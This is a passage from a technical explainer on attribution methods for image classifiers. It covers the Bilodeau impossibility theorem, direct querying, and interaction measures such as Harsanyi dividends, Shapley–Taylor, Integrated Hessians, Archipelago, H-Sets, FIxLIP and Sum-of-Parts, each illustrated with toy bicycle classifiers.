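Both totals weight every set equally, and most sets keep about half of the features. A user who only wants to know the effect of hiding one region might not care how the classifier responds to images with half their features removed. The bounds also concern two polynomials chosen to be difficult. You et al. show that scoring suitable groups of features eliminates the error, which is the idea behind their Sum-of-Parts model.

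### Behaviour near the image

Separate scores can also fail to show how the output would respond if one feature changed a little. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns users who try to infer this response from the scores of a complete and linear method. It holds even for classifiers whose features don't interact.

Completeness and linearity determine the scores of a classifier without interactions. If the contribution of pixel i is h_i(x_i), completeness applied to that function alone makes the pixel's score h_i at the image minus h_i at the baseline. Linearity then ensures that the pixel keeps this score when we add the other pixels' functions. So the score depends on h_i at two brightness levels and on nothing in between. (If the baseline is a whole distribution, the second value is an average over it.)

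Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Here are its contributions in three classifiers that are otherwise identical, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Brightness of the pixel | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 (photograph) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

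The pixel's score is 0.3 in all three classifiers. Making the pixel slightly brighter raises the output of the first, lowers that of the second and doesn't affect the third. The scores are still equal because the classifiers also differ between the baseline and 0.7, and those differences offset the ones between 0.7 and the pixel's value of 0.8 in the photograph.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user has to choose between two hypotheses about the classifier's behaviour near the image, for example that brightening the pixel raises the output or that it lowers it. The user can apply any rule to the scores, including a random one. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all classifiers for which the first is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly picks the second,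 again in the worst case. Someone who ignores the scores and picks the second hypothesis with probability q has a specificity of 1 − q and a sensitivity of q, which add up to 1. The theorem states that with a complete and linear method, no rule does better:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible classifiers must let us change a classifier outside a neighbourhood of the image without changing it inside, which piecewise linear functions allow. Second, the baseline must put some weight outside that neighbourhood, so that the change affects the scores. We can then always find a pair like classifiers 1 and 2, with the same scores but different behaviour near the image. If the rule returns the second hypothesis with probability q for those scores, it does so for both classifiers, so its specificity is at most 1 − q and its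 sensitivity is at most q.

ReLU image classifiers are piecewise linear, so the first assumption is easy to meet. The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It doesn't apply to LIME with its usual settings, because LIME isn't complete under them, but the example still applies. Classifiers 1 and 2 have the same output on every copy of the photograph in which each pixel is either original or at the baseline. Any method that queries only such copies must therefore produce the same map for both classifiers. Insertion and deletion tests that set removed pixels to the baseline also score any given map the same for both.

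The plain gradient avoids this problem if the neighbourhood is small enough, because it differs between the three classifiers (1, −1 and 0). The size matters because a classifier could change direction just beyond the range that the gradient describes. For example, the function x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. That gradient isn't a useful guide to any change a stored photograph can record, because one step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, several times the sine term's wavelength.

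*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method designed without completeness and cites the theorem as a reason. Without completeness, this proof of failure no longer applies, but the scores may still be uninformative.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on the question the user asks. In all three classifiers, setting the pixel to its baseline value lowers the output by 0.3, which is exactly its score. For a classifier without interactions, a complete and linear method gives the exact effect of setting a pixel to its baseline, but in the worst case it is useless for predicting the effect of small changes. The gradient has the opposite problem, since it doesn't distinguish a pixel that the classifier ignores from one whose effect has saturated.

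### Whether trained networks are worst cases

A natural reply is that the theorem describes the worst case, and training doesn't produce worst cases. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over every classifier in the class, so one contrived function is enough to make them low. A method could be right about nearly every network people would train and still do no better than guessing by this standard.

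The reply has some force against the polynomials of You and colleagues, which need two-thirds of the features to be present before their output changes. It has less force against the three bicycle classifiers, because needing two wheels and accepting either one are both reasonable ways for a network to recognise a bicycle. The mechanism behind the theorem also occurs in ordinary networks. Much of the credit in an Integrated Gradients map can come from nearly black pictures at the start of the path, where the classifier may not respond as it does near the photograph.

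Bilodeau and colleagues point out that many attribution methods have also failed in practice. Those failures weaken the reply, but they could have causes other than the mechanism in the theorem, such as unfamiliar images or a poorly chosen baseline.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, clarify what the reply would have to establish. They start with all the functions that the model might be, given what the user knows and the prediction for one input. They then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

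By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but they become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients likewise become informative if the user knows that the function is smooth. The results are for tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave the implications for images to later work. They do note that networks trained to resist small perturbations often have gradients that people find easier to interpret.

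The claim that trained networks aren't worst cases needs support. It would be enough to show, for instance, that the network's output changes slowly within a stated distance of the image. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties, or provide explanations that they guarantee over a whole region around the input. An ordinary attribution map includes neither, so the user is trusting that the network is well behaved and can't confirm this from the scores.

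### Querying the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what the user wants to know, then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out. They report that this can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. The tasks they consider include describing the model's behaviour near an input, detecting reliance on a spurious feature, and recourse (finding a change that would lead to a different decision).

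In the parked car example, the user can tell the classifiers apart with one query, by covering wheel A and checking whether the output is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. To tell apart the classifiers that differ near the photograph, the user can raise the pixel's brightness from 0.8 to 0.85, which changes its contribution to 0.35, 0.25 or 0.3, depending on the classifier. The hospital that worries about a watermark can remove it from a few hundred X-rays and count how many predictions change.

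Some questions take more queries, such as whether any small change to a region would flip the prediction. If 5% of the changes in the chosen range would flip it, 90 random queries have about a 1% chance of missing them all. Ninety queries is still far fewer than the 1,000 LIME makes by default. If only one change in a million flips the prediction, random queries will probably miss it, and the user would need a search that follows the gradient.

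A grey patch over a wheel makes an image as unfamiliar to the classifier in a direct query as in a deletion test. But in a direct query the user can choose an alteration that suits the question. Pasting a photograph of a real car over the wheel, for example, gives an image closer to the street scenes the classifier would be used on. Scores computed in advance, by contrast, have already been averaged over whatever fillings the method used.

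The approach also requires access to the model. A bank's customer who receives only a list of scores can't query the model, and the theorem matters most for this person. The user must also start with a question. A map can still suggest one, as it did by highlighting the watermark on the horse photographs, and a few queries can then settle whether the suspicion is right.

The choice of which regions to cover can mislead the user. If either wheel is enough for the classifier, covering only wheel A or only wheel B changes nothing, and a user who stopped there would conclude that the classifier ignores the wheels. Covering both gives 0.3, which shows that the classifier does use them. With three regions, we can try every combination. With 60 superpixels there are 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples, so the user needs a way to decide which groups to test.

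## Scoring groups of regions and their interactions

To decide which groups to test, the user needs a measure of what regions do jointly, and game theory offers one in the Harsanyi dividend. The dividend m(T) of a set T is what the set adds beyond the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it:

$$m(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} m(R) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

For the two wheels, this is v({A,B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅). The three bicycle classifiers that share one attribution map have these dividends:

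| Set | Both wheels needed | Wheels add separately | Either wheel enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wheel B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both wheels | 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0 | 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6 |
| Frame | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Frame with one or both wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dividends of all the subsets of S, including the empty set's 0.1, add up to v(S), so the full list of dividends contains the same information as v. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the regions in its set, so each wheel gets 0.3 whether both wheels are needed (0.6 / 2) or either is enough (0.6 − 0.6 / 2).

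A negative dividend often means that two regions are redundant, but it can also mean that one region suppresses the other's effect. Suppose a wheel adds 0.6 to "bicycle" unless an engine is also visible, and the engine alone changes nothing. The dividend of wheel and engine is then 0.1 − 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.6, the same as for two redundant wheels. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) studied this ambiguity in models of tabular data. Pairwise interaction values alone never distinguished the two cases. Labels that also used a feature's effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of the other features were correct about three-quarters of the time. In the bicycle example, the dividends of single regions are enough to distinguish the cases, because redundant wheels have 0.6 each, while the wheel and the engine have 0.6 and 0.

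### Stopping at pairs

Sixty superpixels have about 10¹⁸ subsets, each with its own dividend. Interaction indices therefore report only sets of up to k regions, usually pairs, and they differ in where they put the dividends of larger sets. They start from the second difference

$$\delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

which is how much region j changes the contribution of region i when the regions in S are visible. If S is empty, this is the dividend of the pair.

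The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference over all sets S of other regions. It equals region i's Shapley value when j is always visible minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. For the wheels, when both are needed, this is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) object in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that these values don't add up to the model's gain over the baseline. For the bicycle, the regions' 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 and the pair's 0.6 add up to 1.4 instead of 0.8. Their index, which scores sets of up to k regions, restores the sum. Each set smaller than k gets only its own dividend, and each set of size k also gets a share of the dividends of the larger sets that contain it.

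*Faith-Shap* (2022) extends KernelSHAP by adding a term for each pair of regions to the linear model that approximates the classifier. It keeps KernelSHAP's weights and still requires the approximation to match the classifier exactly on the baseline and the photograph. Without the pair terms, the method returns the Shapley values.

For the bicycle, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both return the dividends themselves, because no set larger than a pair has one. They differ for the classifier that outputs 1 only when all three regions are visible. Its single dividend, of 1, belongs to the triple:

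| Index, stopping at pairs | Each region | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three indices treat interchangeable regions alike, give a region that never changes v a score of zero, and are linear in v. Shapley–Taylor correctly shows that no region has an effect alone, but its stand-in predicts 1/3 for every picture with two regions, where the classifier outputs 0. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 on pictures with one or two regions, so its total squared error is half as large. But it gives each region a negative score, even though no region ever lowers the output. A user can't tell from any row of the table that the interaction involves three regions.

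An image with d regions has d(d−1)/2 pairs. For 60 superpixels, computing all 1,770 pair dividends takes 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 queries, less than twice LIME's default of 1,000. The indices take many more queries because they average over the sets S, which in practice means sampling them. A photograph of 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, so a pixel-level method has to use derivatives or score only some of the pairs.

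### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply Integrated Gradients twice. The score of pixel i is itself a function of the image, so a second application can divide that score among all the pixels. The part that goes to another pixel j is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

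Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The method's values for all ordered pairs of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself, add up to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline.

These values give the right sign for an interaction, but their sizes are not dividends. For the smooth bicycle formula 0.1 + 0.6ab + 0.2c, each wheel has an Integrated Gradients score of 0.3. The second step splits that score into 0.15 for the wheel itself and 0.15 for the other wheel. Counted in both orders, the pair gets 0.3, half of its dividend of 0.6, and each wheel appears to have a separate effect of 0.15 although a wheel alone does nothing. When either wheel is enough, the values are 0.45 for each wheel by itself and −0.15 for each order of the pair.

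ReLU networks need an extra step. Take ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 when both wheels are fully visible and 0 when either is missing. The dividend of the pair is 1. But the function is flat on one side of the line a + b = 1 and a sloping plane on the other, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the line itself, where they don't exist. All of the interaction is in the kink, and a numerical integral will miss it. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, which rounds off the kink:

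$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

The network needs no retraining. A larger β brings the activation closer to ReLU, but the integral then needs more steps. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of steps that grows with β². A smaller β takes less computation, but the scores then describe a network that differs more from the one in use.

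In the example, the pair's share approaches 0.35 as β grows. For the product ab, which has the same outputs on all four combinations of wheels, the share is 0.5. As with Integrated Gradients, the result depends on how the classifier responds to partly faded pictures.

Integrated Hessians can detect interactions that don't show up at all in separate feature scores. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is on. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores when both features are on as when both are off, but Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both are on. The Hessian at the input alone would miss this interaction because the trained network is saturated there, so its second derivatives are zero.

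Their quantitative tests used small inputs. To check accuracy, they trained a network to predict a sum of 20 pairwise interactions among ten random features, then removed the highest-scored interactions first. According to the paper's text, Integrated Hessians beat every other method, but according to the caption of the plotted results, it beat every method except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index. The timing tests went up to 500 features, about a hundredth of the number of pixels in a photograph.

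### Archipelago and MoXI

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use superpixels and ordinary queries, so they need no derivatives. Their method, Archipelago, measures the interaction of a pair in two settings, once with the rest of the photograph visible and once with the rest blank:

$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\delta_{ij}(N \setminus \{i,j\})^2 + \delta_{ij}(\emptyset)^2\Bigr]$$

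Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups and scores each group I as v(I) − v(∅), its effect on an otherwise blank picture. Using two settings helps it detect interactions among three or more regions. If the classifier needs all three regions, the second difference for the wheels is 0 on a blank picture but 1 when the frame is visible.

Squaring the differences removes their sign, so the wheels have a strength of 0.36 whether both are necessary or either is enough. The group's score doesn't distinguish these cases either, because the two wheels together add 0.6 in both. The unsquared differences, which the method has already computed, do distinguish them. With the frame visible, the difference is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 when both wheels are necessary and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6 when either is enough.

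Tsang and colleagues have a good reason for not using the interaction as the group's score. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" together may be less negative than the sum of their separate effects, which makes the interaction positive. A reader who saw only that positive number would think the words made the review more positive. Reporting both the group's score and the interaction, with their signs, avoids this mistake.

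Checking only two settings also requires assuming that no interaction depends on a particular mixture of more than three original and blanked-out regions. The ResNet that classified partly blacked-out photographs as crossword puzzles seems to violate this assumption, because the black squares and their arrangement affected its prediction.

Tsang and colleagues compared group scores on photographs with human labels of the objects. For the highest and lowest tenth of scores, Archipelago reached an AUC of 0.919 and Integrated Gradients 0.786. A high AUC here means that the scores separate segments of the predicted class from other segments, so the comparison tests plausibility.

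*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) introduces MoXI, a method that looks for one group of regions that gives a confident prediction. MoXI reduces the computation required from exponential to quadratic. Its insertion version starts from a blank picture and repeatedly adds whichever region gives the highest output. Its deletion version looks for the region whose removal lowers the output most. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) compare their own method with the insertion version.

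Each version can miss one kind of interaction, so running both is safer than relying on one. When the classifier needs both wheels, deletion starts with a wheel, but insertion picks the frame first because adding one wheel to a blank picture doesn't raise the output. When either wheel is enough, deletion picks the frame first because removing one wheel changes nothing. Insertion handles this case well, choosing one wheel, then the frame, then the other wheel.

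### H-Sets

H-Sets, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, looks for interacting groups of individual pixels:

1. Segment Anything, a general segmentation network, divides the photograph into objects and parts.
2. In one of these segments, H-Sets starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score.
3. It computes this pixel's second derivatives with all other pixels at the photograph and adds the pixels whose value exceeds 0.5. It continues from the added pixels until the set has 2,000 pixels, or 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs.
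4. It repeats this until it has five sets, then scores each set.

Like Integrated Hessians, H-Sets needs a smooth replacement for ReLU. Mehrotra and colleagues chose a different one because SoftPlus gave noisy patterns.

The search in step 3 has two weaknesses. First, it uses second derivatives only at the photograph, where Janizek and colleagues found that saturation can hide an interaction. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that saturation makes these derivatives unsuitable for scoring, but it can also stop the search from finding a pair. Second, the search keeps only values above a positive threshold, so it would discard a pair of redundant wheels, whose second derivative in the smooth bicycle formula is −0.6.

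The score for a set begins with its integrated directional gradient (IDG):

$$\text{IDG}(T) = \int_0^1 \bigl|\nabla F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\cdot \hat{a}_T\bigr|\,d\alpha$$

The vector â_T has length 1 and points from the baseline to the photograph, using only the pixels in T. H-Sets draws random subsets of the set and adds up their IDG values. Mehrotra and colleagues call this an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend. But the dividend adds some terms and subtracts others, while this sum has only positive terms. If we treat each wheel as one feature and count each subset once, the smooth versions of the three bicycle classifiers give:

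| Quantity | Both wheels needed | Wheels add separately | Either wheel enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend of the pair | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| IDG of one wheel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| IDG of both wheels | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| H-Sets score of the pair | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The H-Sets score can't show redundancy, and in this example it doesn't show whether the wheels interact. Restoring the minus signs wouldn't fix this, because without the absolute value and the scaling to length 1, the IDG of a set is the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores, and the dividend of every group would be zero. So the information about interactions has to come from the search.

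The example also contradicts two properties that Mehrotra and colleagues claim. They state that the scores of the sets never add up to more than the change in output, but the wheels alone get 1.02 when the output rises by only 0.8. They also state that the score is linear. The scores of a classifier and its negative should then cancel, because the two classifiers sum to zero everywhere, but both get the same positive score. The proof in the supplement to *H-Sets* reaches linearity by leaving out the absolute value.

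A map can still rank pixels well if its scores aren't dividends. Mehrotra and colleagues measured this with ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours. The table gives the average drop in output on ImageNet as the highest-scored pixels disappear, so higher is better:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
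| Archipelago | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| MoXI | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

H-Sets did best of the six methods in the main comparison on all four networks, and again on CUB. The DeepLIFT row comes from the supplement. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and scores each feature separately, yet it beat H-Sets on two of the four networks.

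The supplement also reports the correlation between the scores of random groups of pixels and the change in output when those pixels are set to baseline values. Archipelago did better than H-Sets on DenseNet with both datasets, and seven of H-Sets' eight correlations were below 0.13, although the supplement describes H-Sets as consistently best.

It isn't clear how much the second derivatives contribute to the ROAD results. On MobileNet, the ROAD score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold changed from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as robustness, but the score would also stay stable if the second derivatives hardly mattered. The compact shape of the maps may account for some of the gain, since Song and colleagues improved ROAD scores just by blurring maps. A comparison with sets of the same size, grown around the same starting pixels without second derivatives, would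 help separate these explanations.

H-Sets took about 24 seconds per image on VGG, compared with 0.13 for Integrated Gradients, 9 for Archipelago and 21 for MoXI. On MobileNet, H-Sets took 46 seconds. It passed one check with a known answer, in which its map for an example image highlighted the small decoy patch that a digit classifier had been trained to rely on.

### Linking words to regions

Models such as CLIP take a picture and a caption and output how similar they are. An explanation should show which words the model matched with which parts of the picture, and one score per region can't do that. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIxLIP, which masks tokens in both the picture and the caption. It then fits a regression to the model's outputs, with a term for each token and each pair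 of tokens.

Each token stays with probability p. At p = 0.5, all masks are equally likely. At p = 0.7, the masked inputs keep more tokens, so they should be closer to ordinary inputs. The regression can also produce a score for each token, which is the token's own term plus p times the sum of its pair terms. At p = 0.7, a bicycle wheel would get 0.42 if both wheels are needed, 0.30 if the wheels contribute separately, and 0.18 if either wheel is enough. At p = 0.5, it would get 0.30 in all three cases.

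A picture of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs in total, counting each patch as a token. CLIP encodes pictures and captions separately, so Baniecki and colleagues can encode m masked pictures and m masked captions, then compare every picture with every caption to get m² outputs. This made the whole calculation about five times faster. They also suggest keeping only the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This filter is risky because a token whose effects cancel, like a feature in exclusive-or, can have an individual score near zero and still take part in a strong interaction.

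To test the word-to-region links, the FIxLIP paper combined up to four photographs into one picture and measured what share of the interaction was positive for the right object and negative for the others. With four objects, a random explanation scores 0.25. Grad-ECLIP, a recent method that scores words and patches separately, got 0.28, Shapley values got 0.37, and FIxLIP with p = 0.7 got 0.85. XCLIP, which includes only word-to-patch pairs, got 0.92 but did badly on insertion and deletion. Methods with separate scores could hardly do well on this test, because their score for a patch can't depend on the word. The test also assumes that the model matches each word with the correct object, but in one of the paper's other examples, the strongest interaction was between "doll" in the caption and a patch showing the word "dollar".

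### Building the prediction from groups

Instead of looking for groups in a finished classifier, You and colleagues build a model that has to use them. Their lower bounds on the error of separate scores motivated the design, which they call Sum-of-Parts. A trained component picks up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image's patches. The original classifier, whose weights stay fixed, makes a prediction from each group with the other patches set to zero. A second trained component gives each group a weight c_i, and the output is

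$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,h(g_i \odot x)$$

where h is the original classifier and g_i ⊙ x is the image with only group i visible. Nobody labels the groups, since the two components learn from the class labels alone.

On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, the original vision transformer had an error rate of 9.7%, compared with 26.7% for Sum-of-Parts. The best alternative, which predicted from only the 20% of patches with the highest SHAP scores, had an error rate of 30.6%. Sum-of-Parts worked about as well with five groups as with 20, but cutting to two added six percentage points to its error rate.

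A network trained only on the shapes of the groups did no better than chance at predicting the class, so the shapes don't appear to reveal the class as ROAR's masks did. The groups covered more of the object when the model was right (64.9%) than when it was wrong (57.3%), which could help a developer check whether the model relies on the background.

The weighted sum is the exact prediction, so at this level the explanation is faithful by construction. But it explains the new model, not the transformer with the 9.7% error. It also leaves the response to each group unexplained. All three bicycle classifiers output 0.7 for a group of the two wheels, so a user still couldn't tell whether one wheel would be enough.

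### Fillings, unfamiliar pictures and long lists

Interactions depend on the baseline as much as separate scores do. If the baseline picture already contained wheel A, the wheels' dividend would be 0 even for the classifier that needs both. The effect can be large for the two pixels that are always equal. The classifier f = x₁ ignores pixel 2, so the pair's dividend is 0 with the interventional value. With the conditional value it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, because either pixel determines the other. For the classifier g, which gives the same output as f on all real images, the interventional dividend is 1 − 6 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −5, nearly all of it from an impossible input.

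The dividend also depends on which output is scored. In the example where two regions each raise the logit by 2, the pair's dividend is 0 for the logit but 0.28 for the probability.

Dividends also rely heavily on the classifier's outputs for unfamiliar pictures. The dividend of the two wheels uses its outputs for the blank picture, each wheel alone, and both wheels without the frame, but not for the original photograph. Errors in these outputs accumulate. If each output had an independent error of the same typical size, a pair's dividend would have a typical error twice that size. For a group of ten regions, whose dividend combines 1,024 outputs, the typical error would be 32 times that size.

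Computing the second difference with the rest of the photograph visible keeps the inputs closer to real images. For 60 superpixels, this also takes 1,831 queries, and no picture has more than two regions missing. The result adds up the dividends of all sets that contain the pair, so it can't separate the pair's own interaction from that of a triple containing it, but it detects redundant wheels and keeps the sign of the interaction. A strange filling for the missing regions can still distort the result.

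Even with reliable values, few people could read 60 separate scores and 1,770 interactions. H-Sets keeps five sets, and Sum-of-Parts works about as well with five groups as with 20. But readers can't tell from a short list how much it leaves out. A tester could measure that by fitting a regression with only the displayed terms and computing R² on fresh masks, as with LIME. For the bicycle classifier that needs both wheels, R² is 0.71 with three separate scores and an intercept, and adding one term for the pair of wheels raises it to 1.
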